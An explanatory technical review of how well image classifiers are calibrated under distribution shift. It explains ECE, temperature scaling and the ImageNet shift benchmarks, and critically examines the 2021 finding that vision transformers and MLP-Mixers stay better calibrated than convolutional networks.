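# Calibration of image classifiers under distribution shift: architecture family compared with model size and pretraining

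## Calibration, distribution shift and the model families compared

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class, such as "otter" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 80% of the pictures it labels with confidence 0.8. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence, as when a hospital passes scans with low-confidence predictions to a doctor. Calibration is hard to maintain under distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the images the classifier receives later, such as blur or drawings in place of photographs.

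Studies from 2017 and 2019 suggested that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated, and that calibration worsened as images moved away from the training data. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) reported that vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, stayed better calibrated than most convolutional networks, and that size and pretraining could not fully explain the gap. They took this as a sign that architecture, meaning the network's structure rather than its training data and settings, played a part.

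### Measuring calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class $\hat Y$ is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that $p_k$ is the confidence $\hat P$. With $Y$ for the true class, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

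$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

This is called top-label calibration because it considers only the class the network picks. A stricter definition applies the same requirement to every class probability. For example, among the images to which the network gives "otter" a probability of 0.3, including those it labels "beaver", 30% should show otters. Minderer and colleagues mainly use the top-label version, which is weaker but more practical.

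Confidence is continuous, so hardly any two images share exactly the same value, and researchers cannot compute the left-hand side of that definition from a finite test set. They therefore sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated network follows the diagonal. The network is overconfident (right less often than its confidence implies) where the plot falls below the diagonal, and underconfident where it rises above. The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

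Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes care of that by weighting each bin by its size. For $n$ images in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence. Lower is better. Suppose a network labels 1,000 images. On 600 of them its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy 0.8; on the other 400 both are 0.6. Then

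$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.06,$$

which papers also write as 6%. Now change one number, so that the network gets 75% of the 400 right. Its average confidence over all 1,000 images is 0.78 and so is its accuracy, yet the ECE has doubled to 0.12: the absolute value keeps overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in the other.

Researchers choose the bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins that each hold the same number of images. This choice affects the result because binning gives a biased estimate of the true calibration error, and the bias varies with the number of bins and the model's accuracy.

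ECE is also hard to interpret without accuracy, because a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero however its predictions are binned. For example, a classifier that ignores the image and gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001 is right one time in a thousand, so it is perfectly calibrated. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in explaining why it reports ECE together with other scores.

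### Temperature scaling

Many networks are consistently overconfident or underconfident, and temperature scaling can correct much of this by dividing all the logits by a single positive constant $T$ before the softmax. For example, a three-class classifier with logits (2, 1, 0) gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged. At $T = 2$ the logits become (1, 0.5, 0) and the probabilities about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while $T = 0.5$ raises the first probability to about 0.87. Changing $T$ doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

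Researchers choose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled images that the network did not train on. This is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class. Guo and colleagues fitted $T$ on 25,000 ImageNet images and tested on another 25,000. They also fitted a separate factor for each class, found that the factors were nearly identical, and concluded that the miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional". A full matrix of adjustable factors did worse, overfitting on datasets with hundreds of classes and failing to converge on ImageNet.

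Temperature scaling also helps in comparing networks. Two networks can differ in ECE only because one trained for longer and became overconfident. Rescaling each with its own $T$ removes that difference, so the remaining gap reflects the networks themselves more closely. For this reason, Minderer and colleagues report every comparison both with and without temperature scaling. Under distribution shift, researchers usually keep the $T$ fitted on unshifted images, because nobody has labels for the shifted ones in real use.

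### Three ways of processing an image

Convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers all take in a grid of pixels with three colour values each and output one logit per class. They differ in how they pass information between parts of the image.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, a 3×3 filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position. Each layer has many filters and works on the output of the layer below. A value depends on 3×3 pixels after one layer of 3×3 filters and on 5×5 after two, so the network combines information from opposite corners of the image only in its deep layers. The standard example is the ResNet, which adds shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past the block, making very deep networks trainable. The number in "ResNet-50" is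 the number of layers.

The vision transformer (ViT) borrows its structure from language processing. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 196 patches. A linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Each layer then applies self-attention. For every patch, the network scores the relevance of all the patches, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and updates the patch with the weighted average of their contents. A small feed-forward network then processes each patch separately. Opposite corners of the image can exchange information in the first layer, and the weights depend on the image's content.

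An MLP-Mixer starts from the same patches but replaces attention with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every input connects to every output. The patches form a table with 196 rows, one per patch, and a column for each feature. The network alternates between a perceptron applied to each column, which mixes information between positions, and one applied to each row, which mixes the features within a patch. The weights between positions are fixed after training, whereas a transformer computes them for each image.

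An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's design before training, and a spatial inductive bias is one about the layout of the image. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together, since its filters are small, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, since it uses the same weights everywhere. If an object moves to the right, the filter responses move right with it. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples. So does an MLP-Mixer, which has separate weights for each pair of positions, so what it learns about the top left of the image does not automatically apply to the bottom right. Both still use some convolution, because cutting an image into patches and applying the same linear map to each is a convolution with a large filter that moves in large steps. Minderer and colleagues speculate that spatial inductive bias plays an important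 role in the calibration differences.

Architectures with fewer built-in assumptions have more to learn from data, and developers usually give them more of it through pretraining. They first train the network on a large general collection. They then fine-tune it by replacing the output layer with one for the classes they want and continuing training, usually for a short time, on the smaller target dataset. Two common collections for pretraining are ImageNet-21K and JFT-300, which has 300 million images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put the full ImageNet-21K at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, while Minderer and colleagues (2021) give 12.8 million images for the version in their experiments. Since transformers and Mixers tend to be heavily pretrained, comparing them with an older convolutional network compares training data as well as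 architecture. Minderer and colleagues also include BiT, a ResNet family with large-scale supervised pretraining, which allows a fairer comparison.

### ImageNet and its shifted versions

"ImageNet" without a suffix normally means a subset of that larger collection, with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. As Mucsányi and colleagues explain, the labels of the separate 100,000-image test set are not public, so researchers report results on the validation images. They use those images as the in-distribution test and five other collections to test models under distribution shift.

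| Test set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | 3.75 million (75 damaged copies of 50,000) | 1,000 | artificial damage to the same pictures |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, same collecting procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | hand-drawn sketches |
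| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of simulated corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, giving 75 versions of every image. The scene and label stay the same, so any loss of accuracy or calibration comes from the corruption alone, and researchers can measure how calibration changes as severity increases. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions because doing so would defeat the benchmark's purpose. Because the shift is synthetic, a network that copes with simulated fog may still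 do poorly on images from an unfamiliar camera.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made ImageNetV2 by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. They searched Flickr for photos uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, with the best dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the models' ranking barely changed. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original levels. ImageNetV2 is therefore a mild shift towards slightly harder photographs of the same kind.

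ImageNet consists overwhelmingly of photographs, and ImageNet-R tests whether a network still recognises its classes in other media. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), ImageNet-R is limited to 200 classes partly because renditions of some objects, such as strawberries, are easy to find while those of others, such as radiators, are hard to find, and partly so that annotators would not have to tell a painted Norwich terrier from a painted Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-Sketch contains only drawings but covers all 1,000 classes. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives its size as 50,000 images, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) gives a slightly higher number and treats its content as a subset of ImageNet-R's.

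ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected for being hard to classify. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), its collectors downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through ResNet-50 classifiers. They deleted every picture that the classifiers got right or for which a classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the collectors then manually removed pictures that contained several objects.

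ImageNet-A keeps only pictures that ResNet-50s misclassified, which complicates comparisons between architectures. Those ResNet-50s have zero accuracy on it by construction, so their ECE equals their average confidence. "Natural Adversarial Examples" reports that the failures carry over reliably to networks that weren't used in the filtering. Even so, the filter was convolutional, and a network of a different design may avoid some of a ResNet's mistakes simply because the pictures weren't selected using its own errors. A lead for vision transformers on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of an architectural advantage than the same lead on ImageNetV2.

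ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Minderer and colleagues keep only the logits for those 200 classes before they evaluate a network. The network can then no longer choose any of the other 800 classes, and the probabilities of the remaining ones go up. The calibration errors on these two sets therefore reflect an easier choice, among fewer classes, than the errors on ImageNet.

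### The earlier findings

Guo and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by comparing an old network with a new one on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 27.8%, but it was overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

They then varied one factor at a time. ECE grew substantially when they made a ResNet deeper with the number of filters per layer held at 64, and when they made a 14-layer ResNet wider. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network but slightly improved its accuracy. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that was best for accuracy.

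Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss, though they say they cannot claim causality. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the negative log-likelihood mainly by becoming more confident in those answers, and a larger network can raise its confidence further. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the likelihood of the test labels got worse, so the network gained accuracy while losing calibration.

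The finding that larger networks are worse calibrated became a general expectation, though the evidence for it was fairly narrow. The experiments on depth and width used convolutional networks trained from scratch on 45,000 small images. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues measured only DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152, whose ECEs were 6.28% and 5.48% before temperature scaling and 1.99% and 1.86% after it. Two networks with almost the same accuracy are not enough to show a trend with size. The 2017 experiments also found that weight decay affected calibration, which was evidence that the training recipe mattered as well as depth and width.

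Those results were for test images from the same source as the training images. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues studied distribution shift. For ImageNet they used one architecture, a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), and varied the method for estimating uncertainty. They tested on ImageNet-C, which has 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. The methods included dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The quartiles of ECE over the corrupted versions of the test set were as follows.

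| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling cut the lower quartile by nearly half but the upper quartile by only about a fifth. This is expected, because $T$ is fitted to clean images and stays fixed when accuracy on corrupted images falls further than confidence. Ensembles degraded least. The dropout results illustrate that ECE does not measure accuracy. Dropout's median ECE was less than half that of the unmodified network, but its median Brier score was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733). The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so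 it also penalises inaccuracy.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded from a comparison of methods that better calibration on ordinary test images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. On ImageNet, they used the same ResNet-50 for every method. They also tested size by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, and the larger networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. They did not vary the type of architecture on ImageNet, and the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer did not yet exist, so they measured the decay in calibration there for only one convolutional network.

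## The 2021 survey of 180 image classifiers

Minderer and colleagues extended measurements of calibration under shift to many networks of different designs, most of which already existed. They released measurements for 180 models from 16 families, each on 79 test sets with 28 variants of the metrics. ImageNet-C accounts for 75 of the test sets, one for each combination of corruption and severity. The other four are the ImageNet validation images, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

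The survey used Google Research's *Robustness Metrics*, an open-source library that can evaluate anything that turns an image into logits. This makes it easy to add another model, however its developers trained it. As a result, the models differ in many ways at once, which affects what readers can conclude about architecture from the survey.

Minderer and colleagues base their main argument on far fewer than 180 models. They build their main figures on seven families, and the reliability diagrams for those families cover 26 models. Fourteen of the 26 are vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT networks, and the claim about convolution depends mostly on those fourteen.

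### The seven families

| Family | Main operation | Training before ImageNet | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP-Mixer | perceptrons on patches | labelled images (JFT-300; one model on JFT-2.5b) | 4 |
| ViT | attention between patches | labelled images (probably JFT-300) | 5 |
| BiT | convolution | labelled images (JFT-300) | 5 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolution | social media images, with hashtags as labels | 4 |
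| SimCLR | convolution | images without labels | 3 |
| CLIP | convolution (3 models), attention (1 model) | images with accompanying text | 4 |
| AlexNet | convolution | none | 1 |

ResNeXt is a variant of the ResNet that splits the filters of each layer into parallel groups. "WSL" stands for weakly supervised learning, which here means training on hashtags as labels. Hashtags describe a picture only loosely, but billions of images already have them. SimCLR is a ResNet trained without labels, using a contrastive loss. Training uses two altered copies of each picture, and the loss is lower when the network represents the two copies similarly and copies of other pictures differently.

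CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, but it learns to match pictures with their accompanying text. It is the only one of the seven that never trains on ImageNet. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the 1,000 classes and picking the closest, a method called zero-shot classification. AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition, represents the older generation.

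An eighth family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, appears only in the appendix. It is convolutional, was trained partly on unlabelled images, and behaves differently from the other families under shift because it is underconfident on unshifted images.

### Fitting the temperature and computing the error

Minderer and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on a random 20% of the ImageNet validation images (10,000) and tested on the other 40,000. They also excluded every corrupted copy of the 10,000 fitting images from ImageNet-C, so that no model was tested on versions of images used to set its temperature. Each model kept the same temperature on all the shifted test sets.

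The survey's 100 bins hold equal numbers of images, so the ECE is the average of the 100 gaps between confidence and accuracy. Each bin holds 400 images on clean ImageNet, 300 on ImageNet-R, 100 on ImageNetV2 and 75 on ImageNet-A. Bins of equal width would hold very uneven numbers of images, because an accurate network gives most images a confidence close to 1.

The ECE variants include equal-width bins, 15 bins instead of 100, squared gaps instead of absolute ones, and versions that include every class probability or treat each class separately. Individual models sometimes change rank between variants. Minderer and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the models that change rank usually differ so much in accuracy that nobody would choose between them on ECE. The best-calibrated families are largely the same under every variant.

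The survey also computed the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which depend on accuracy as well as calibration. To separate the two, it fitted a straight line for each test set that predicts a model's score from its classification error, then examined the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A model with a negative residual has a better score than its accuracy predicts. The families compared in much the same way on this measure as on ECE.

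### Comparing families at equal accuracy

Minderer and colleagues plot every model as a point, with classification error on the horizontal axis and ECE on the vertical axis. Lower is better on both, so the best models lie towards the bottom left. They plot the two together because calibration error and classification error tend to rise together. In a table of average ECE per family, a family of accurate models would look well calibrated partly because it is accurate.

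One model dominates another when it has both lower classification error and lower ECE. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model dominates it, and a family's Pareto set consists of the models that no other model in the family dominates. On clean images, the larger models in most families are more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so each of these families forms a curve that descends to the right on a plot of ECE against classification error. The exception is ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models are both more accurate and better calibrated.

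In the appendix, the small ViT-B/32 has a classification error of 0.194 and an ECE of 0.010, while the much larger ViT-H/14 has an error of 0.118 and an ECE of 0.017. (The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.) Neither dominates the other, because ViT-H/14 has the lower error and ViT-B/32 has the lower ECE. A BiT network with 101 layers and three times the usual width has an error of 0.176 and an ECE of 0.028. ViT-H/14 dominates it, but ViT-B/32 doesn't, because its error is higher.

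No ViT in this example has an error of exactly 0.176, so comparing the two families at that accuracy requires estimating the ECE of such a ViT. A straight line between the two ViT points gives an ECE of about 0.012 at that error, less than half the BiT network's 0.028. Minderer and colleagues make the same comparison by eye across whole curves. By saying that ViT models are better calibrated than BiT models "at any given accuracy", they mean that the ViT curve lies below the BiT curve wherever the two cover the same range of accuracy. They add that changing the size of a BiT model moves it along the BiT curve but not onto the ViT curve.

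This is weaker evidence than a regression would give. A regression could include family, size, amount of pretraining and classification error as separate variables, and estimate how much ECE changes with one of them when the others stay fixed, with a margin of uncertainty. Minderer and colleagues fitted no such model, and the lines used to compute the residuals have classification error as their only predictor. With four or five models per family, a regression with many variables would have had little data to fit, and plotting the curves at least shows the reader every point. But the plots don't quantify architecture's contribution, and the reader has to judge whether two curves of four or five points are really separate.

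### Clean ImageNet

Before temperature scaling, the results for MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT overlap. All three are accurate and well calibrated compared with AlexNet and the two ImageNet networks that Guo and colleagues measured in 2017. CLIP is well calibrated for its accuracy. On these results alone, a large convolutional network with good supervised pretraining is about as well calibrated as a transformer, and there is no sign that architecture affects calibration.

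After temperature scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer have the lowest calibration error at a given accuracy, followed by BiT and then by SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. The families overlapped before scaling because differences in average confidence hid the differences that a single temperature can't fix.

After scaling, a 50-layer BiT network has an ECE of about 1.85%, almost the same as the older ResNet-152 of Guo and colleagues (1.86%). The two studies use different binning, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that BiT's good calibration before scaling came mostly from a better average level of confidence, and that four years of progress in training ResNets had done little to reduce the error that remains after scaling.

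Minderer and colleagues conclude cautiously that, on clean images, non-convolutional families can do as well as convolutional ones, "if not better". The differences are also small in absolute terms, with an ECE of 1% for ViT-B/32 and 2.8% for the BiT network in the example above. Differences in accuracy will usually matter more to someone choosing a model for clean photographs, as the same researchers found when they assigned penalties to errors and abstentions.

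### Corrupted images

The differences between families grow under corruption. As ImageNet-C severity rises from 1 to 5, classification error and ECE increase for nearly every family, but ECE increases more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for BiT, SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. This holds with and without temperature scaling. Most models are slightly overconfident on clean images and become more overconfident as the corruption gets more severe. A temperature fitted on clean images can't correct this added overconfidence.

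A transformer's ECE could rise more slowly on blurred images simply because the model keeps more of its accuracy, since classification error and calibration error go together. Minderer and colleagues note that some link between the two is expected in any model, because random noise in the outputs would worsen both. The effect of architecture therefore depends on whether the transformer is still better calibrated than the convolutional network when both make the same number of mistakes.

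The appendix has the numbers to check this. For each family, Minderer and colleagues took every model on every version of ImageNet-C, without averaging over corruptions or severities, and fitted a power law

$$\text{ECE} = a\,x^{k},$$

where $x$ is the classification error as a fraction and the ECE is the one after temperature scaling. The constant $a$ is the ECE that the curve reaches when every answer is wrong. The exponent $k$ sets how fast ECE grows with error. At $k = 1$ they grow in proportion, so twice the error means twice the ECE. They fitted a second curve to each family's results on the four other test sets together. The table gives both sets of constants, and the ECE that each formula yields at a classification error of 50%.

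| Family | ImageNet-C: $a$, $k$ | ECE at 50% error | Other four sets: $a$, $k$ | ECE at 50% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.10, 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.30, 1.46 | 0.11 |
| ViT | 0.09, 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.25, 1.31 | 0.10 |
| BiT | 0.23, 1.31 | 0.09 | 0.28, 1.32 | 0.11 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 0.19, 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.27, 1.08 | 0.13 |
| SimCLR | 0.09, 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.36, 1.73 | 0.11 |
| CLIP | 0.07, 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.59, 3.45 | 0.05 |
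| AlexNet | 0.13, 3.24 | 0.01 | 0.43, 3.64 | 0.03 |

On ImageNet-C, BiT has about twice the ECE of ViT at 50% classification error. The ECE of ViT is roughly 9% of its classification error throughout, while that of BiT grows about 2.5 times whenever its classification error doubles. The 95% confidence interval for $a$ is 0.08 to 0.10 for ViT and 0.20 to 0.25 for BiT, and the interval for $k$ is 0.92 to 1.05 for ViT and 1.20 to 1.40 for BiT. Neither pair of intervals overlaps, so ViT's accuracy alone does not explain why its ECE rises more slowly.

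SimCLR doesn't fit the pattern. It is a ResNet, but at 50% error its ECE matches that of ViT and MLP-Mixer. CLIP, which is mostly ResNets here, has a lower ECE still, and AlexNet has the lowest of all. This is partly because networks reach 50% error at different levels of corruption. AlexNet misclassifies a large share of clean photographs, so mild corruption is enough, whereas a large ViT gets there only on badly damaged images. Comparing the families at equal error therefore favours the weaker networks, while comparing them at equal severity favours the accurate ones. ViT is better calibrated than BiT in both comparisons, but clearly better than SimCLR only at equal severity.

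### New photographs, renditions and difficult pictures

Minderer and colleagues find that the families compare much the same way on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as on clean ImageNet. Models that are Pareto-optimal on clean images remain so on all three datasets, and ECE and classification error correlate strongly. The researchers conclude that one can "reasonably hope" that good calibration on familiar images carries over to unfamiliar ones.

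Ovadia and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite two years earlier, but they compared methods for estimating uncertainty, mostly on one network design, rather than families of networks. A difference between families can persist under a shift that removes the benefit of an adjustment fitted on clean images.

The claim about Pareto-optimality could be true even if the transformers' lead comes mainly from accuracy. The most accurate model on a test set is always Pareto-optimal, whatever its calibration, because no other model can beat it on both accuracy and calibration. If the same large transformer is the most accurate on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, it stays Pareto-optimal even if its ECE becomes mediocre.

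The power laws suggest that this is part of what happened. On the four other test sets combined, the formulas give an ECE at 50% error of 0.10 for ViT and 0.11 for both MLP-Mixer and BiT, so the twofold gap on ImageNet-C nearly disappears. The confidence intervals for $k$ overlap almost completely, at 0.68 to 1.63 for ViT and 0.83 to 1.59 for BiT. They are wide because each family has only a handful of models and four test sets, compared with 75 versions in ImageNet-C. The fits neither show nor rule out a real difference between ViT and BiT on these sets. ResNeXt-WSL does somewhat worse, with an ECE of 0.13.

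Pooling four such different test sets may also blur differences within each. ImageNet-A should disadvantage BiT and SimCLR, since both are ResNets and its collectors filtered the images with ResNet-50s. It is therefore somewhat surprising that BiT comes so close to ViT. Overall, the evidence that ViT and MLP-Mixer stay better calibrated than a comparable convolutional family is strong for synthetic corruption and weak for natural shifts, at least at equal accuracy.

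### Architecture and training recipe

Minderer and colleagues write in the abstract that their results suggest that "architecture is a major determinant of calibration properties". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they "speculate that model architecture, and in particular its spatial inductive bias" plays an important role. Their reason is that the two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions. They reach this view by elimination, treating architecture as a natural candidate to explain whatever size and pretraining don't.

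The survey is observational. It compares finished models, without assigning training recipes to architectures at random or holding the recipe fixed while changing the architecture. The families differ in optimiser, regularisation, image resolution and fine-tuning schedule as well as in layer type, so a plot of ECE against classification error can show that the families differ but not which of these choices is responsible.

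SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL are convolutional, but SimCLR learned without labels and ResNeXt-WSL learned from hashtags, so a difference between them and ViT could come from the supervision alone. Minderer and colleagues also see supervision as relevant, pointing out that both families are worse calibrated than ResNets with ordinary supervised training. Supervision also complicates the comparison with EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which is the only family in the survey whose developers used label smoothing, a technique that lowers confidence during training. That leaves BiT as the main convolutional family whose pretraining resembles that of ViT and MLP-Mixer.

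Minderer and colleagues' table of models lists all five BiT networks as "BiT-L", which means they were pretrained on JFT-300. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) use the letter for the pretraining data rather than the network's size: S for ImageNet, M for ImageNet-21K and L for JFT-300. An automatic pipeline labelled the JFT-300 images, and about 20% of the labels are wrong. The table gives JFT-300 for three of the four MLP-Mixers and the larger JFT-2.5b for the fourth.

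The table doesn't list pretraining data for the ViT models, but it can be inferred from their accuracy. ViT-H/14 has a classification error of 11.8% in the survey. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports an error of 11.45% for ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300 and 14.7% for ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ViT-H/14 in the survey was therefore almost certainly pretrained on JFT-300, and the smaller ViT models probably were too. If so, ViT, BiT and all but one of the MLP-Mixers were pretrained on the same images, which rules out a difference in pretraining data, the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap between them.

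The BiT and ViT recipes still differ in optimiser and weight decay. Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained BiT by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0001. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a weight decay of 0.1. The two optimisers apply weight decay differently, so the factor of 1,000 between these values exaggerates the difference in effective decay. But stronger weight decay improved calibration in the 2017 experiments of Guo and colleagues, so stronger effective decay, rather than attention, could produce some of the ViT advantage.

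Fine-tuning also differed between BiT and ViT. For ImageNet, Kolesnikov and colleagues fine-tuned BiT with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. A network trained on an image labelled 90% otter and 10% beaver learns not to give all its probability to one class, so MixUp directly affects confidence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe no such step for ViT. They fine-tuned at up to 518×518 pixels for their best ImageNet results, while Kolesnikov and colleagues used 384×384 crops for most BiT networks and 480×480 for the largest.

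Dosovitskiy and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared the compute needed to pretrain ViT and earlier networks. They warned that the optimiser, schedule and weight decay might affect the comparison as well as the architecture, so for a fairer test they trained their own ResNets with Adam and the same weight decay as the transformers. Comparing the calibration of those ResNets and the transformers would have removed part of the confounding. Minderer and colleagues instead cite the original paper by Kolesnikov and colleagues for BiT.

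Temperature scaling addresses some of these concerns. A recipe that only raises or lowers a model's overall confidence will have little effect on ECE after scaling, and the gap between ViT and BiT on clean images appears only after scaling. A recipe could still confound the comparison if it changes which images a network is confident about, or how its confidence responds to corruption. Weight decay and MixUp could plausibly do both, and the survey doesn't test whether they do.

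CLIP is the only family in the survey that includes both convolutional networks and a transformer trained the same way. It has three ResNets and one ViT, and Minderer and colleagues call the family well calibrated for its accuracy. If convolution alone made networks poorly calibrated, the three ResNets should be worse calibrated than the ViT, but the paper mentions no such difference. This is weak evidence, because CLIP classifies by matching images with class names and its ResNets differ from its ViT in size. The grouping also shows that "family" in this survey sometimes means a way of training rather than a type of network.

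The survey contains fewer independent observations than models. The five BiT models share one recipe, so they are closer to one observation about convolutional networks than to five, and the same goes for the five ViTs. Only three families in the survey have supervised pretraining on hundreds of millions of images, one with convolutions and two without. The two without convolutions also both cut the image into patches. Adding more sizes of BiT or ViT would make the curves more precise but would not increase the number of families.

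## Experiments on model size and amount of pretraining

The 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues can attribute differences in calibration to architecture only if it rules out model size and pretraining as explanations. They tested size by comparing existing models. They tested pretraining more carefully, by also training new networks and changing one factor at a time.

### Model size

On clean ImageNet, the larger models in most families have a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. ViT-B/32 has 88 million parameters (trainable weights) and an ECE of 0.010, while ViT-H/14 has 633 million parameters and an ECE of 0.017. The BiT family runs from R50x1, a 50-layer network with 25.5 million parameters, to R152x4, which has 152 layers, four times the width and 936.5 million parameters. The error of R152x4 is 0.08 lower than that of R50x1, but its ECE is 0.009 higher.

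Calibration error rises with model size, as Guo and colleagues found in 2017, but the effect is small. A 37-fold increase in parameters adds less than one percentage point to BiT's ECE. Even the direction is uncertain for BiT, because it depends on the number of bins used to compute the ECE.

Changing only the size of a BiT model does not give it the calibration of a ViT, because it stays above the ViT curve of ECE against classification error. Smaller BiT models have lower ECE, but even R50x1, the smallest in the survey, has an ECE of 0.0185, compared with 0.017 for the largest ViT. An even smaller BiT might have a lower ECE, but it would make more mistakes. Larger BiT models make fewer mistakes but have higher ECE.

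ResNeXt-WSL is the exception to the size trend, as its larger models are better calibrated. Its four models all have 101 layers and differ only in width, with 88 million to 829 million parameters. Minderer and colleagues left the explanation to future research. BiT and ResNeXt-WSL are both convolutional, so convolution alone can't determine whether calibration gets better or worse with size.

At high corruption severities on ImageNet-C, the trend reverses for most families, and larger models have a lower ECE than smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. For MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT, Minderer and colleagues also plotted each model's errors relative to those of the largest model in its family. As severity increased, both classification error and ECE tended to rise more slowly for the larger models. ECE changed much less than classification error.

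This reversal may be a by-product of accuracy, since larger models misclassify fewer corrupted images. Each power law fitted to ImageNet-C covers all the sizes in a family, and on the ViT curve ECE falls from about 0.055 at 60% error to about 0.037 at 40% error. A large ViT could therefore be better calibrated than a small one on blurred images only because it classifies more of them correctly. The paper doesn't compare small and large models at the same error, which would be needed to tell whether size helps beyond that.

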